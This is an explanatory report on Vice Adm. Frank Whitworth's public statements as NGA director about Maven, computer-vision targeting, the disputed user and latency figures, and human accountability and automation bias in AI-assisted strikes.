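# Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth's public statements on NGA, Maven and artificial intelligence

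## Who is Frank Whitworth, and what was NGA's part in Maven?

Frank Whitworth is a retired US Navy vice admiral who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) from June 2022 to November 2025. NGA is the US intelligence agency for imagery and maps. Its analysts study satellite and aerial images to work out what is where on Earth, which they call geospatial intelligence, or GEOINT. While he was director, NGA ran the computer-vision side of Maven, the Pentagon's best-known programme for finding military targets with artificial intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) described the offices that shared Maven, including NGA, as "largely tight-lipped" about it. But Whitworth discussed it at conferences, before Congress and with reporters, so much of what outsiders know about those years comes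 from him.

Whitworth came to NGA as a career intelligence officer. He had been head of intelligence for Joint Special Operations Command, for US Africa Command and for the Joint Staff, and deputy director for computer network operations at the National Security Agency (Smith, 2026, *Frank Whitworth III Named Satellogic President*). He still held the Joint Staff post when the president nominated him to lead NGA in January 2022 (Strout, 2022, *President nominates new chief for National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency*). In August 2024 he told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2024) that he had "35-plus years of experience, especially in targeting", the work of finding, identifying and choosing what to strike. That experience shows in how he talked about AI, because he mostly wanted to know whether it helped someone identify an object correctly.

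Since leaving NGA, Whitworth has worked for companies that sell to the customers he served there. He was chief executive of r4 Federal, which does AI work for defence and intelligence clients. In March 2026 he became an adviser to Satellogic, which operates imaging satellites and whose customers include defence and intelligence agencies. He became its president in September 2026, with a role in its defence and intelligence products. He therefore has a commercial interest in anything he has said about satellite imagery or military AI since he left office. He had an institutional interest when he made his earlier statements, because he led an agency that wanted more computing power and more people for this work, as he said openly.

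### NGA's missions and the director's powers

Whitworth liked to sum up NGA in three words: targeting, warning and safety, the last meaning safety of navigation. He did so in November 2024 in the Council on Foreign Relations conversation *Transforming Terrain*.

For targeting, NGA analysts find objects that a commander might attack and say how sure they are of each identification. For warning, they establish what is normal at a place, such as which vehicles are there and how they move, and then look for changes that might mean trouble. Safety of navigation covers charts and airfield data, so that pilots know about new obstructions near runways and ships' crews know about newly found seamounts. Whitworth tied all three to "distinction", a term from the law of armed conflict for telling combatants from non-combatants, which he extended to telling any dangerous object from a harmless one.

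About 16,000 people did this work when he spoke in 2024, including about 9,000 in northern Virginia and 3,500 in St. Louis. Another 1,000 to 1,500 worked alongside military forces, mostly at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as space. Whitworth said those staff did not need his permission to help a commander.

NGA belongs to the intelligence community, so Whitworth took guidance from the director of national intelligence. NGA is also a combat support agency of the Pentagon, which pays its staff, so he also reported to the secretary of defense through the under secretary for intelligence and security. Maven began in the under secretary's office, and the official then in charge there decided to give it to NGA.

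The role of NGA's director extends beyond the agency's own staff because the director of national intelligence delegates to him the job of "functional manager" for GEOINT. Whitworth said that if someone needs to set a standard for intelligence from imagery, that is where he is "supposed to be in charge". According to NGA's *About Us*, the director also manages GEOINT for the Pentagon and heads the National System for Geospatial Intelligence, the wider group of organisations that produce and use it. In October 2022 Whitworth put the functional management office directly under himself, and in the 2023 speech text published by NGA (2023) he called common standards the top priority for better integration.

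This power is limited to geospatial intelligence. When a reporter at the Defense Writers Group asked about other kinds of AI, Whitworth replied, "I am only the functional manager for Geospatial-Intelligence." He also declined to say that he would impose NGA's standards on commercial firms in general, though he expected models on GEOINT systems to meet them. AGAIM, his scheme for accrediting such models, was based on his authority as functional manager.

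### How a computer-vision model finds an object

Computer vision is software that recognises things in images. The sort NGA uses works in four steps.

1. People label images. An analyst marks the objects of interest in a large set of pictures, for example by drawing a box around each aircraft and naming its type, in a form that software can read. This is data labeling.
2. Engineers train a model on the labelled images. The model is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers. A training program compares the model's guesses with the analysts' labels, nudges the numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over.
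3. New images go through the trained model. Engineers call this inference, and every image costs some computing power.
4. Detections come out. Each one is a place in the image that the model has marked as, say, a launcher, usually with a score for how strongly the pattern matches.

A detection is a candidate that an analyst may confirm, reject or correct, and the corrections can become labels for the next round of training.

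Whitworth explained why this is harder from orbit than at an airport. A traveller at a face-recognition gate wants the camera to succeed, and the face fills about 80 percent of the picture. NGA's analysts look for objects that their owners are often hiding and that take up, he said, "two one hundred thousandths of a percent" of the field of view. That is one part in five million, or about 20 pixels in a picture 10,000 pixels wide and 10,000 high. He said he had blurred the figure on purpose, so it gives only a rough sense of scale.

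NGA analysts already record what they see in a searchable archive, as entries called "structured observations". Labeling for a model is a separate task in a different format, and Whitworth acknowledged that it was "an additional tax on their time". He did not expect models to solve this problem by training themselves. He told the Defense Writers Group that clever adversaries would try to confound the training data, and he trusted an analyst with decades of experience to notice and recalibrate the model.

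### From Project Maven to NGA Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply this technique to surveillance footage, especially drone video. Cameron Stanley, who later led the project and now heads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), recalled the problem in a March 2026 demonstration, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. He said people stared at screens for up to 16 hours a day, got tired and missed things, and the software was meant to point them to what deserved a look. Whitworth described the project's purpose more vaguely at the Council on Foreign Relations, saying it was there "to excite the defense sector" about commercial AI.

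In 2022 the Biden administration divided the project. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the CDAO paid for software licences and managed the text functions, while NGA took the geospatial work, including the production of computer-vision models. NGA assumed its leadership role in January 2023. Whitworth credited the under secretary for intelligence and security with choosing NGA, and defended the choice on the principle of doing the hardest thing first. NGA had the most image data and the networks to move it, so a system that worked there should work elsewhere.

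NGA then made its part of Maven a program of record, the Pentagon's term for a programme with formal requirements and its own budget line. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reported that the designation took effect on 7 November 2023, after nine months of work on requirements and approvals. From then on the official name was NGA Maven.

Despite the name, people confused NGA's program with the Maven Smart System, which is software built mainly by Palantir. Military staffs use the software to see detections on a map together with many other kinds of data. In Stanley's demonstration, a user clicks on an object, the system turns it into a detection and passes it into a workflow, and the software then proposes ways of striking it and suggests which weapon or aircraft to use. NGA's models provide one of the system's inputs. Others include troop records, logistics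 and supply data, and by September 2026 the Pentagon was adding budget data as well, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

Whitworth blurred the distinction between NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System at the Council on Foreign Relations. When his interviewer asked whether Maven was the AI product that NGA used for computer vision, he replied that it was "a graphical user interface and ultimately a decision process", which describes the Maven Smart System. A little later he used both names but joined them with "by extension", as if the Maven Smart System were an outgrowth of NGA's own programme. Palantir's publicity also confused the two in 2024, as do many news reports. The distinction affects how to read his figures, because people log in to the Maven Smart System, whereas detections come from models of the kind NGA Maven produces, and a statement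 that "Maven" is growing could refer to either.

The division of labour was also less clear-cut than in CSIS's summary. NGA administered parts of the Maven Smart System itself and served as authorising official, the role responsible for accepting the security risk of running a system on government networks. This became public mainly because the Pentagon decided to take those duties away.

### The 2026 transfer to the CDAO

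On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of the fiscal year, 30 September. NGA Maven had already been a program of record for more than two years, which shows that the two are different programmes. DefenseScoop obtained the four-page memo, and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) also reported on it. Feinberg moved "system administration, oversight, support activities, and related responsibilities" for the Maven Smart System from NGA to a program office in the CDAO. He gave the authorising role to the under secretary for research and engineering and moved the contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir.

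Particle.news' *Pentagon Makes Palantir's Maven an Official Program of Record*, summarising a Reuters report, reported a 30-day deadline for the change of oversight. DefenseScoop counted almost two dozen tasks due by the end of September. Feinberg allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timelines if a task threatened to disrupt service to military users.

The Pentagon does not seem to have said publicly that it finished on time, but the signs suggest that the CDAO had taken charge. By early August an Army colonel, Molly Solsbury, had become the CDAO's program director for the Maven Smart System, and CDAO's *Colonel Melissa Solsbury* places her post within research and engineering. But DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026) also quoted an official saying that the department was still "continuing to evaluate programmatic options".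 Eight days before the deadline, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) still described the new status as something Feinberg had directed. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps widened its access to the system on 1 October. That was the first day of the new fiscal year, which would fit a programme that had just gained its own budget line, though the date alone is weak evidence. The system may not stay at the CDAO, because Feinberg asked for a study of whether it should move to a new office for command and control.

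NGA appears to have kept its computer-vision work. Feinberg's order concerned the Maven Smart System, and Katrina Manson, who wrote a 2026 book on Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that under the order's wording "nothing would change" for NGA's Maven, at least in theory, though she meant to check. Five weeks after the memo, Bredenkamp (2026), in *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, told a House subcommittee that NGA analysts use computer vision "like those within the Maven program" and asked for money for AI. Her statement shows that NGA uses such models, but not who now builds them all. Stanley made this less clear in September when he said of the military's algorithms that "we're developing" them, without specifying whether he meant his office or the whole department.

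Army Lt. Gen. Michele Bredenkamp has directed NGA since 5 November 2025, according to NGA's *Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp*. She also took over the post of functional manager. In a May 2026 speech, she said that NGA was finishing a new framework for its use of AI, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026).

### Where his words come from

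Whitworth's public statements come in several forms, some more trustworthy than others. His prepared speeches and written testimony are the most deliberate. An agency can check these texts before release, so their wording on sensitive points is probably intentional. NGA published his 2023 keynote as prepared, so he may have departed from it on stage. The text in Whitworth (2025), *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, is labeled "remarks as delivered".

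Transcripts of live conversations record Whitworth's answers to questions he had not chosen, but they also contain transcription errors. The Defense Writers Group transcript has gaps marked "[inaudible]" and several obvious mishearings. In one, Whitworth is quoted as saying that he is addressing a shortage of computing power "with my change of command", where he must have meant his chain of command. The same transcript includes one prepared passage, the announcement of AGAIM. Whitworth told the reporters that he normally spoke off the cuff but would read the announcement aloud because he wanted it to be precise.

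Press reports are the least complete record of Whitworth's statements, and for some remarks the only one. Reporters quote a few remarks and paraphrase the rest. For example, Albon (2025), in *Geospatial-intelligence agency aims for more AI resources in 2025*, summarized NGA's priorities as more funding for AI computing and more work on trust and expertise among its staff. Such reports are good enough to show the direction of his policy but are a weaker source for numbers, especially numbers about "Maven" when the reporter has not said which Maven is meant.

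## How fast did he say Maven was growing, and what do his figures measure?

Whitworth's first big number for computer vision was a count of detections that may not have included Maven's. In his GEOINT Symposium speech of May 2023, as NGA published it, he said that analysts had taken in about 1.5 million detections a day "from multiple providers". He said NGA had begun feeding these into its analysts' workflow, from its own models and from commercial suppliers, "as well as more than 18 million detections from Maven". The "as well as" suggests that he counted Maven separately. He gave no period for the 18 million, which would be only twelve days' worth at the others' daily rate. *From Seabed to Space and The Future of the NGA*, an account in Trajectory Magazine from the symposium's organiser, gives the 1.5 million without the words "from multiple providers", so a reader could easily take it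 for Maven's daily output.

Analysts recorded about 5 million structured observations over the previous year, according to the same speech. At 1.5 million detections a day, models would produce nearly 550 million detections in a year, or about 110 for every observation an analyst recorded. This ratio is unsurprising because a model that detects the same parked aircraft in ten images produces ten detections. A detection count therefore mostly reflects how much imagery was processed and by how many models, and is a poor measure of how much anyone learned.

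Whitworth was more guarded in 2024. The United States Geospatial Intelligence Foundation, which runs the symposium, summarised his May speech in *GEOINT 2024 Keynote* (2024). The summary lists five goals for AI but gives no count of users or detections. That August he told the Defense Writers Group that the number of detections per day was rising "precipitously" and the number of models "significantly", but declined to give either number: "I don't think we need to show those metrics." In May 2025 he spoke of "the millions of detects we get a day", which could mean a modest rise since 2023 or a very large one.

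By April 2025 Whitworth was measuring Maven's growth by its number of users. In an interview in Colorado Springs that month, reported in Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year*, he said use had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000 people. On 14 May Whitworth (2025), in *2025 HASC Testimony on National Security Space Programs*, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that over 20,000 people were actively using NGA Maven, through more than 35 tools belonging to the military services and the combatant commands. A week later, in his keynote in St. Louis, he repeated the 20,000 figure and said these users were spread over three "security domains", meaning separate networks for different levels of classification. He also said the user base had more than quadrupled since March 2024 and more than doubled since January.

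### Working the user numbers backwards

Maven had fewer than 5,000 users in March 2024 if its user base more than quadrupled to reach 20,000, and fewer than 10,000 in January 2025 if it more than doubled after that month. Assuming 5,000 and 10,000 users on those dates, the first doubling took about ten months and the second less than five.

The second doubling looks stranger given the dates, because Whitworth cited about 20,000 users in early April and again on 21 May. If the user base had doubled between January and early April and kept growing at that pace, it would have passed 25,000 by late May. He may have been repeating a count that his staff made in the spring. Or the growth may have come in a jump, as would happen if a military service connected NGA's models to a tool that thousands of people already used.

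A figure from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, is harder to reconcile with Whitworth's. Rear Adm. Liam Hulin, CENTCOM's deputy director of operations, spoke at the same Georgetown University conference as Whitworth on 29 August 2024. Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’* covered the conference. Hulin said that CENTCOM had about 13,000 accounts on the Maven Smart System. That is more than Whitworth's figures allow for the whole military five months later.

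| Date | Who gave the figure | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Worked back from Whitworth's May 2025 keynote | Under 5,000 | Active users of NGA Maven |
| August 2024 | Hulin | About 13,000 | Maven Smart System accounts at CENTCOM |
| August 2024 | Hulin | About 2,500 | CENTCOM users who log in at least a few times a week |
| January 2025 | Worked back from Whitworth's May 2025 keynote | Under 10,000 | Active users of NGA Maven |
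| April 2025 | Whitworth, in Defense Daily | About 20,000 | Users of the Maven Smart System |
| May 2025 | Whitworth | 20,000 or more | Active users of NGA Maven |

The most likely explanation is that Whitworth's "active" users were something like Hulin's regular users, though Whitworth did not define the term in his testimony or his keynote. According to Hulin, only 2,500 of CENTCOM's 13,000 account holders, or 19 percent, were regular users. If Whitworth was counting similar users, the figures do not conflict, and CENTCOM would have supplied a quarter or more of all active users in January 2025. That share is plausible for a headquarters that Hulin described as a heavy user.

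It is also unclear which system's users Whitworth was counting. In April, Defense Daily gave the 20,000 figure for the Maven Smart System, and in May he gave the same number, with the same growth, for NGA Maven. This looks more like one count under two names than two separate counts. If he meant everyone who received NGA's detections through any of the 35 tools, including the Maven Smart System, the total should have been larger than a count for the Maven Smart System alone. It is also unclear how he counted people across the three networks, since someone with a login on each could be one user or three.

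Contracts are a rougher measure of demand, but they do not depend on how anyone defines a user. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), the CDAO awarded Palantir $513 million in 2024 to expand access to the Maven Smart System, and the Army bought another $795 million of licences in the week of Whitworth's keynote. NGA paid Palantir $28 million, partly to give more of its analysts access. The Pentagon expected many more people to use the software. The spending is much weaker evidence about NGA's computer-vision models, because people also use the software to view other things.

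### Two different figures of 80 percent

Whitworth used the figure of 80 percent for two different things in the spring of 2025.

One of Whitworth's figures measures latency, the delay in running inference. He told The Cipher Brief in April that latency had "improved 80% in just one year". In the keynote he dated the improvement to the year after NGA Maven became a program of record, roughly November 2023 to November 2024. An 80 percent cut would reduce a ten-minute delay to two minutes.

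The other was the targeting workflow, the sequence from sensing an object to attacking it. In his House testimony he said that NGA Maven had shortened it "by as much as 80 percent". A week later, in the keynote, he used almost the same sentence but replaced the number with "a substantial amount". He did not explain the change, but secrecy is an unlikely reason because NGA had put the testimony on its public website.

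Faster inference cannot account for a workflow gain of that size unless inference originally took up most of the workflow's time. If a targeting cell needs two hours from start to finish and the models account for ten minutes of that, cutting the models' delay by 80 percent saves eight minutes, or less than 7 percent of the total. The rest of the gain would have to come from the steps people perform or from moving information between them.

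"As much as" also means that 80 percent is a best case. In both texts, Whitworth then described one targeting cell in a recent exercise that cut its time from sensing to engagement "from hours to minutes". If the 80 percent refers to that cell, its original time must have been under five hours, because cutting five hours by 80 percent still leaves a full hour. He did not name the unit or the exercise, and he gave no figure for a typical cell.

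Whitworth gave a more modest example to the Defense Writers Group in August 2024, when a reporter asked about NGA's work on Gaza. He said one product had at first taken about 600 staff hours and now took about 200. These figures are easier to interpret because they give times from before and after the improvement. But he credited good database work as well as computer vision, so AI's share of the saving is unknown.

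### Twenty people at Fort Bragg against 2,000 in Iraq

In the May 2025 keynote, Whitworth also compared two targeting cells, the teams that find targets and pass them to the forces that strike. He said that in the 2003 Iraq war, more than 2,000 people worked in the cell for time-critical targets, which must be struck before they move or vanish. He said a team of 20 from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps at Fort Bragg had recently used NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System to "match and even exceed" that cell's performance.

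Whitworth named no source, but his wording closely follows Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the corps for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The study makes the same comparison, says the Iraq cell is widely considered the most efficient in US military history, and immediately turns to the Army's hope of making a thousand targeting decisions an hour. Whitworth made the same points in the same order.

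Whitworth's account also differed from Probasco's. She credited the Maven Smart System, and he named NGA Maven before it. She wrote that the corps could "match" the Iraq cell. Whitworth added "exceed", perhaps based on a later exercise, though he did not cite one. If he was relying on her study, "recently" was a loose description, because she and her team finished their interviews in February 2024, fifteen months before he spoke.

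The comparison is between the numbers of people each cell needed to reach similar performance. Probasco did not define performance, which could mean targets per hour or minutes per target. She published no measurements for either cell, explaining that details of a system still in use were not appropriate to publish. She relied on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, on press reports and contract announcements, and on watching one development exercise in June 2023.

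The two cells also worked under different conditions. The corps developed its methods in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war. The headcounts may also measure different things. Probasco put roughly 20 people "in" the Fort Bragg cell but wrote that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff, which could include many people who supported it from outside. She did not say whether the 20 included the software company engineers who worked beside the soldiers during Scarlet Dragon.

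The largest gap in the figures is accuracy. Neither Probasco nor Whitworth said how often either cell identified an object correctly, missed a real target or mistook a civilian object for a military one. Those rates matter most for a director who put distinction at the centre of his agency's work. Probasco's evidence on accuracy is anecdotal. Soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. It is reassuring that they noticed, but it also means that the models were sometimes bad enough for trained users to prefer working without them.

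The software may still reduce the number of people needed. Probasco wrote that without it, staff collected data, sought permission to fire and matched weapons to targets by hand. Hulin described similar work at CENTCOM, where staff used to read data off one system and retype it into another, a practice they called "swivel chair integration". The Maven Smart System now gives them 179 live data feeds in one place. Software that eliminates retyping will save a lot of labour even if its computer-vision models are mediocre. The Fort Bragg result, though limited, is therefore better evidence for the Maven Smart System than for NGA's part of the work.

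### Computing power and analysts' time

At the Georgetown conference in August 2024, Whitworth said that limited computing power was holding Maven back. Detections and models were both "way up", but on "the same level of compute that you had in 2017". He said the system was starting to slow down and that NGA was "already seeing evidence of that".

The computing load grows quickly because each model has to run on every image in which the objects it detects might appear. If the numbers of images and models both doubled, NGA would need about four times as much computing. NGA did not fully control the number of models, because users could build their own in Maven.

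This complaint is hard to reconcile with the 80 percent improvement in latency, because August 2024 falls within the year for which Whitworth later claimed it. NGA might have made its models more efficient, received new hardware late in the year, or measured the delay for a single image without counting its time in a queue, but he did not say. By May 2025 the agency had modern equipment. Citing figures from Amazon Web Services, he said that NGA was the largest user of Nvidia's H100 AI chips in Amazon's classified cloud. He still expected computing power to run short as the number of satellites grew, even if latency kept improving, and he asked industry to help.

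Whitworth was also short of analysts' time for labeling data. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024 that he had once been asked whether NGA should encourage early retirement for staff who were uncomfortable with AI. He said it was "about the fastest meeting I've ever had", because people with twenty to forty years of experience were the ones he needed to train the models.

But those analysts already had a full day's work. Whitworth said at both Georgetown and the Council that labeling would take about 15 percent of their time, which is more than an hour of an eight-hour day. He said they would fairly ask which of their warning tasks to drop, so the agency pays for the labeling.

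In August 2024 Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group about Sequoia, a contract for outside data labeling with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million. On 30 September, NGA (2024) said one company would receive orders worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years. That would average about $100 million a year if NGA ordered the full amount over seven years, which it is not committed to do. Only part of the money was for Maven, since Sequoia also covers other NGA programmes, the wider Pentagon and models that work with text. A year later NGA gave the contract to Enabled Intelligence of Falls Church, Virginia, according to NGA's *Contract Announcements* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract* (2025) described the work as helping AI systems to tell objects apart.

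Sequoia addresses the shortage of analysts' time more clearly than the need for their expertise. If veteran analysts are the best teachers, as Whitworth argued, a contractor's labels will be as good as theirs only if its staff have similar experience or NGA's analysts check the work, which also takes analysts' time. Whitworth hoped that labeling would one day become a natural part of an analyst's job, so that NGA could stop paying for it, but he would not guess when.

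### What outsiders found

On 9 September 2024, less than two weeks after the Georgetown conference, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA announced that they would jointly evaluate how effectively NGA had brought Maven into its own operations and fielded it to the rest of the department (DoD OIG, *Project Announcement*, 2024). They issued their classified report, DODIG-2026-055, on 10 February 2026, three months after Whitworth left. DoD OIG (2026) offers no redacted version.

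The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) contains a one-paragraph public summary of the results. The inspectors found that NGA had made "significant progress" in both respects and had begun using Maven operationally across its analytic workforce and the combatant commands. These findings support the general direction of Whitworth's statements, but the summary contains no data on users, detections or latency, so it cannot confirm his figures.

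The inspectors also found that NGA had no formal process for prioritising, standardising and sustaining Maven's current and future AI capabilities. They noted that this was outside the scope of their evaluation, but it bears directly on the bottleneck Whitworth described, because when models multiply faster than computing power, someone has to decide which ones to build and keep running. The finding is also awkward for Whitworth because he had called common standards the top priority for better integration. The inspectors asked NGA to write down such a process, with milestones and a way for users to submit and rank requests. Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2026), from the Pentagon inspector general's office under its newer name, lists that single recommendation as open. On 29 June 2026 the office began checking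 on its unresolved AI recommendations, including this one, as announced in Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026).

The reported user count kept rising after Whitworth left. In September 2026 Harper reported in DefenseScoop that more than 100,000 personnel used the Maven Smart System. Compared with 20,000 in the spring of 2025, that is a doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace Whitworth had described for the year before. But the comparison is only meaningful if both numbers count the same kind of user. If 19 percent of account holders were active across the military in 2025, as at CENTCOM in 2024, then Whitworth's 20,000 active users already implied about 100,000 accounts. If Harper's figure counts accounts, regular use might hardly have grown, though the Army's $795 million of new licences makes this hard to believe.

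## Who did he say is responsible when AI helps find a target?

Whitworth said a human commander is responsible. At the Council on Foreign Relations in November 2024, an audience member asked whether he judged decisions involving AI by a different standard from those people make alone. "Accountability is still with a commander," Whitworth replied. He called NGA Maven and the Maven Smart System an aid to decisions and "not a decision-maker". He had said much the same to the Defense Writers Group that August, when he wanted to reassure people that there would be no "singularity where a code takes over and makes decisions".

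Whitworth also gave a share of the responsibility to people other than the commander, who answers for the strike. On a podcast that the Washington AI Network (2023) recorded in December, he said that for the proper training of models "the buck stops with us", meaning NGA. At the Council, when his interviewer asked whether contractors had to respect American values, he pointed to the buyer, the official who decides whether a product is acceptable. He did not say who answers if a commander reasonably trusts a confident identification that turns out to be wrong.

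Placing the decision with the attacker also let NGA distance itself somewhat from that decision. On the podcast, Whitworth said the United States gave Ukraine a lot of information but "we don't do the targeting for them". The journalist Bob Woodward, who was in the audience, then asked whether NGA would give targeting information to Israel. "We wouldn't necessarily call it a target," Whitworth said, and Woodward told him this was "not even a half answer".

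### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Whitworth described targeting to the Council as a cycle that starts with objectives and guidance. A commander says what the operation is for, and rules of engagement set out what forces may attack. Analysts then look for targets that fit and gather information on them. He called this step target discovery and development, and said it was where computer vision "makes its money", because software can search far more imagery than people can.

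The next step is positive identification, which NGA supplies. An analyst judges whether the object is what it appears to be and states a level of confidence, using words such as "possible", "probable" and "confirmed". Whitworth told the podcast audience that these words have defined meanings, even if they drive people "nuts". The rules of engagement for each campaign typically say how much confidence an attack requires. He called the required level a policy decision and something of a "moving target", though he said the United States set a very high standard.

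The decision belongs to the target engagement authority, the commander or official with the power to approve an attack. That person has to consider more than the target's identity, including whether the attack is necessary and whether the expected harm to civilians is proportionate. The Maven Smart System also helps with this decision by showing which munitions and aircraft are available. US doctrine ends the targeting cycle with an assessment of what the attack achieved, a stage Whitworth left out of his account.

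NGA formally provides a judgement and someone else gives permission to strike, but the judgement can settle the matter. Whitworth said on the podcast that imagery alone is sometimes enough to justify dropping a bomb. In such a case, the commander is accountable for a decision based almost entirely on what an analyst saw. In his May 2025 keynote, Whitworth called ensuring positive identification the "prerogative" of the president, the defense secretary and the engagement authorities they appoint. Yet he had told the Council that NGA made more of these identifications than just about any other US agency. The most likely reading is that NGA proposes an identification and the engagement authority accepts it or asks for more information.

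### Why he called distinction hard

Whitworth thought that Americans grow up understanding humanity, necessity and proportionality, three of the principles he listed from the law of armed conflict. He said distinction was different because people do not grow up able to tell whether an image shows a combatant. He told the Defense Writers Group that this was one of the hardest tasks in targeting, and that a mistake could oblige the country to apologise.

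His favourite illustration was the comparison with an airport's face-recognition camera. Defense Daily's *Images from Space for Maven Depend on Analysis of Tiny Field* reports that he also used it at a Palantir event. By his figures, the traveller's face fills a share of the camera's picture four million times larger than the share one of NGA's objects fills in its image. In an image of a billion pixels, the face would cover 800 million pixels and the object 200.

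Whitworth was not always consistent about the figure for NGA's objects, which he kept vague to hide the resolution of US satellites. On the 2023 podcast he gave a number ten times larger, which the published transcript corrects to "one five-millionths". The corrected number matches his later figure if it means a fraction of the whole picture.

The comparison explains the difficulty of finding objects better than the difficulty of identifying them. Two hundred pixels might show that an object is a truck but not whether it carries rockets or flour. At the Council, a questioner asked about missile launchers that look like civilian vehicles. Whitworth said "mobiles are still that hard", and recalled that running Central Command's work on movable targets for the 2003 Iraq war was one of the hardest things he had ever done.

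At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* in spring 2024, former homeland security secretary Jeh Johnson asked about the 2021 strike near Kabul airport, in which US forces hit the wrong vehicle. Whitworth said there were always lessons, but did not name one, and contrasted American self-criticism with Russia's conduct in Ukraine. The strike is a difficult case for his argument because the human judgement he trusted failed there.

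### How far he went on autonomy

At the Council in November 2024, Whitworth raised the question of autonomy himself. He said he did not know whether targeting would ultimately become autonomous. He thought autonomous targeting was "certainly not an American way of war for offensive operations" but probably was for defence, and he deferred to his superiors. He had given some idea of what he meant by defence on the 2023 podcast, where he described a "very, very hypothetical" case of training algorithms to go after an enemy's autonomous vehicles.

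He had sounded more open to offensive uses in the spring 2024 lecture. Asked about drones, he brought up Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field many more autonomous vehicles. He said NGA would help such programmes "especially on defense but on offense if that's what is needed", and would make sure the vehicles carried the means to identify enemies. That would move identification from an experienced analyst, whom he had presented as the main safeguard, to software on the vehicle. It does not strictly contradict what he said in November, since a drone can identify a target and still wait for a person's approval.

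Whitworth also spoke imprecisely about human control. Specialists usually say that a person is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack without that person's approval, and "on the loop" if the person supervises and an attack goes ahead unless they stop it. On the podcast, Whitworth said that a human would be "on this loop" and that he had no guidance to take humans "out of the loop", without explaining the difference. His statements about accountable commanders make more sense if a person has to approve each attack.

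He also based his position on his orders. He said on the podcast that removing humans from the process would be a conscious decision "at the highest levels", "and I have not gotten that guidance". At the Council he said that letting machines decide whom to hit was "certainly not what I've been instructed to do". A serving officer could hardly say otherwise, but it means his assurance applied only as long as those instructions stayed the same.

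By June 2025, Whitworth was saying that people needed the humility to accept help with so much data, and that a model might need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check", according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says*. In practice, the model would have to give low scores when it is likely to be wrong, and the workflow would have to send doubtful cases to a person. Neither helps when a model gives a high score to a mistake, so someone also has to check the high-scoring answers, at least in the targeting, warning and navigation work he applied the remark to.

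### A thousand decisions an hour

Time is the biggest practical difficulty for his position. In the May 2025 keynote, Whitworth said Army leaders wanted units to use Maven to make a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. One person making these decisions one at a time would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people, the number in the cell at Fort Bragg, shared them equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. This is only an illustration, as Whitworth did not describe any such division of work.

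The aim of a thousand decisions an hour is less alarming because the decisions include dismissals. Rejecting a detection that is obviously a shadow takes a moment, and a thousand decisions might produce only a few strikes. Even so, if people and software together got 99 percent of the decisions right, they would make ten mistakes an hour. They would miss some targets and could mistake civilians for fighters.

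Whitworth told the same audience that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. In the next sentence he said the best way to measure a year's progress was "how quickly you're running inference". That measure does not help his case, because a model can get faster without making fewer mistakes.

People who work at this speed may also stop checking what the software proposes. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an aid that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had participants do a simulated flight task, some with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid and others without one. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A targeting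 cell differs greatly from a simulated cockpit, but Maven's users also have an aid that directs their attention and is right often enough for them to trust it.

Critics of human control as a safeguard go further, arguing that a commander can remain legally accountable long after losing the time, information or confidence to disagree with the software. In that case, they say, the commander still signs the order but adds little to the decision and mainly serves as someone to blame.

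Whitworth replied that approval is the last step in a longer process, and that analysts may have spent days identifying a target that a commander approves in a minute. Commanders, he said, can see from the stated confidence levels which identifications are weak. He also said NGA trained its analysts against confirmation bias, the habit of seeing what one expects, and used checklists for identification. He argued that AI could itself be a guardrail, because a model does not get tired and could double-check someone who had worked for 18 hours.

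The last point depends on whether the analyst or the model looks first. If an analyst makes a judgement and the model then checks it, the model provides something like a second opinion. But Whitworth usually described the model searching the imagery first and flagging places for the analyst to check. That order saves the most time, but it is also the most likely to produce automation bias. Soldiers in Probasco's study switched off algorithms whose accuracy was falling, which is some evidence that users resist this bias. However, those soldiers had noticed the decline, and automation bias is mostly a problem when users miss such failures.

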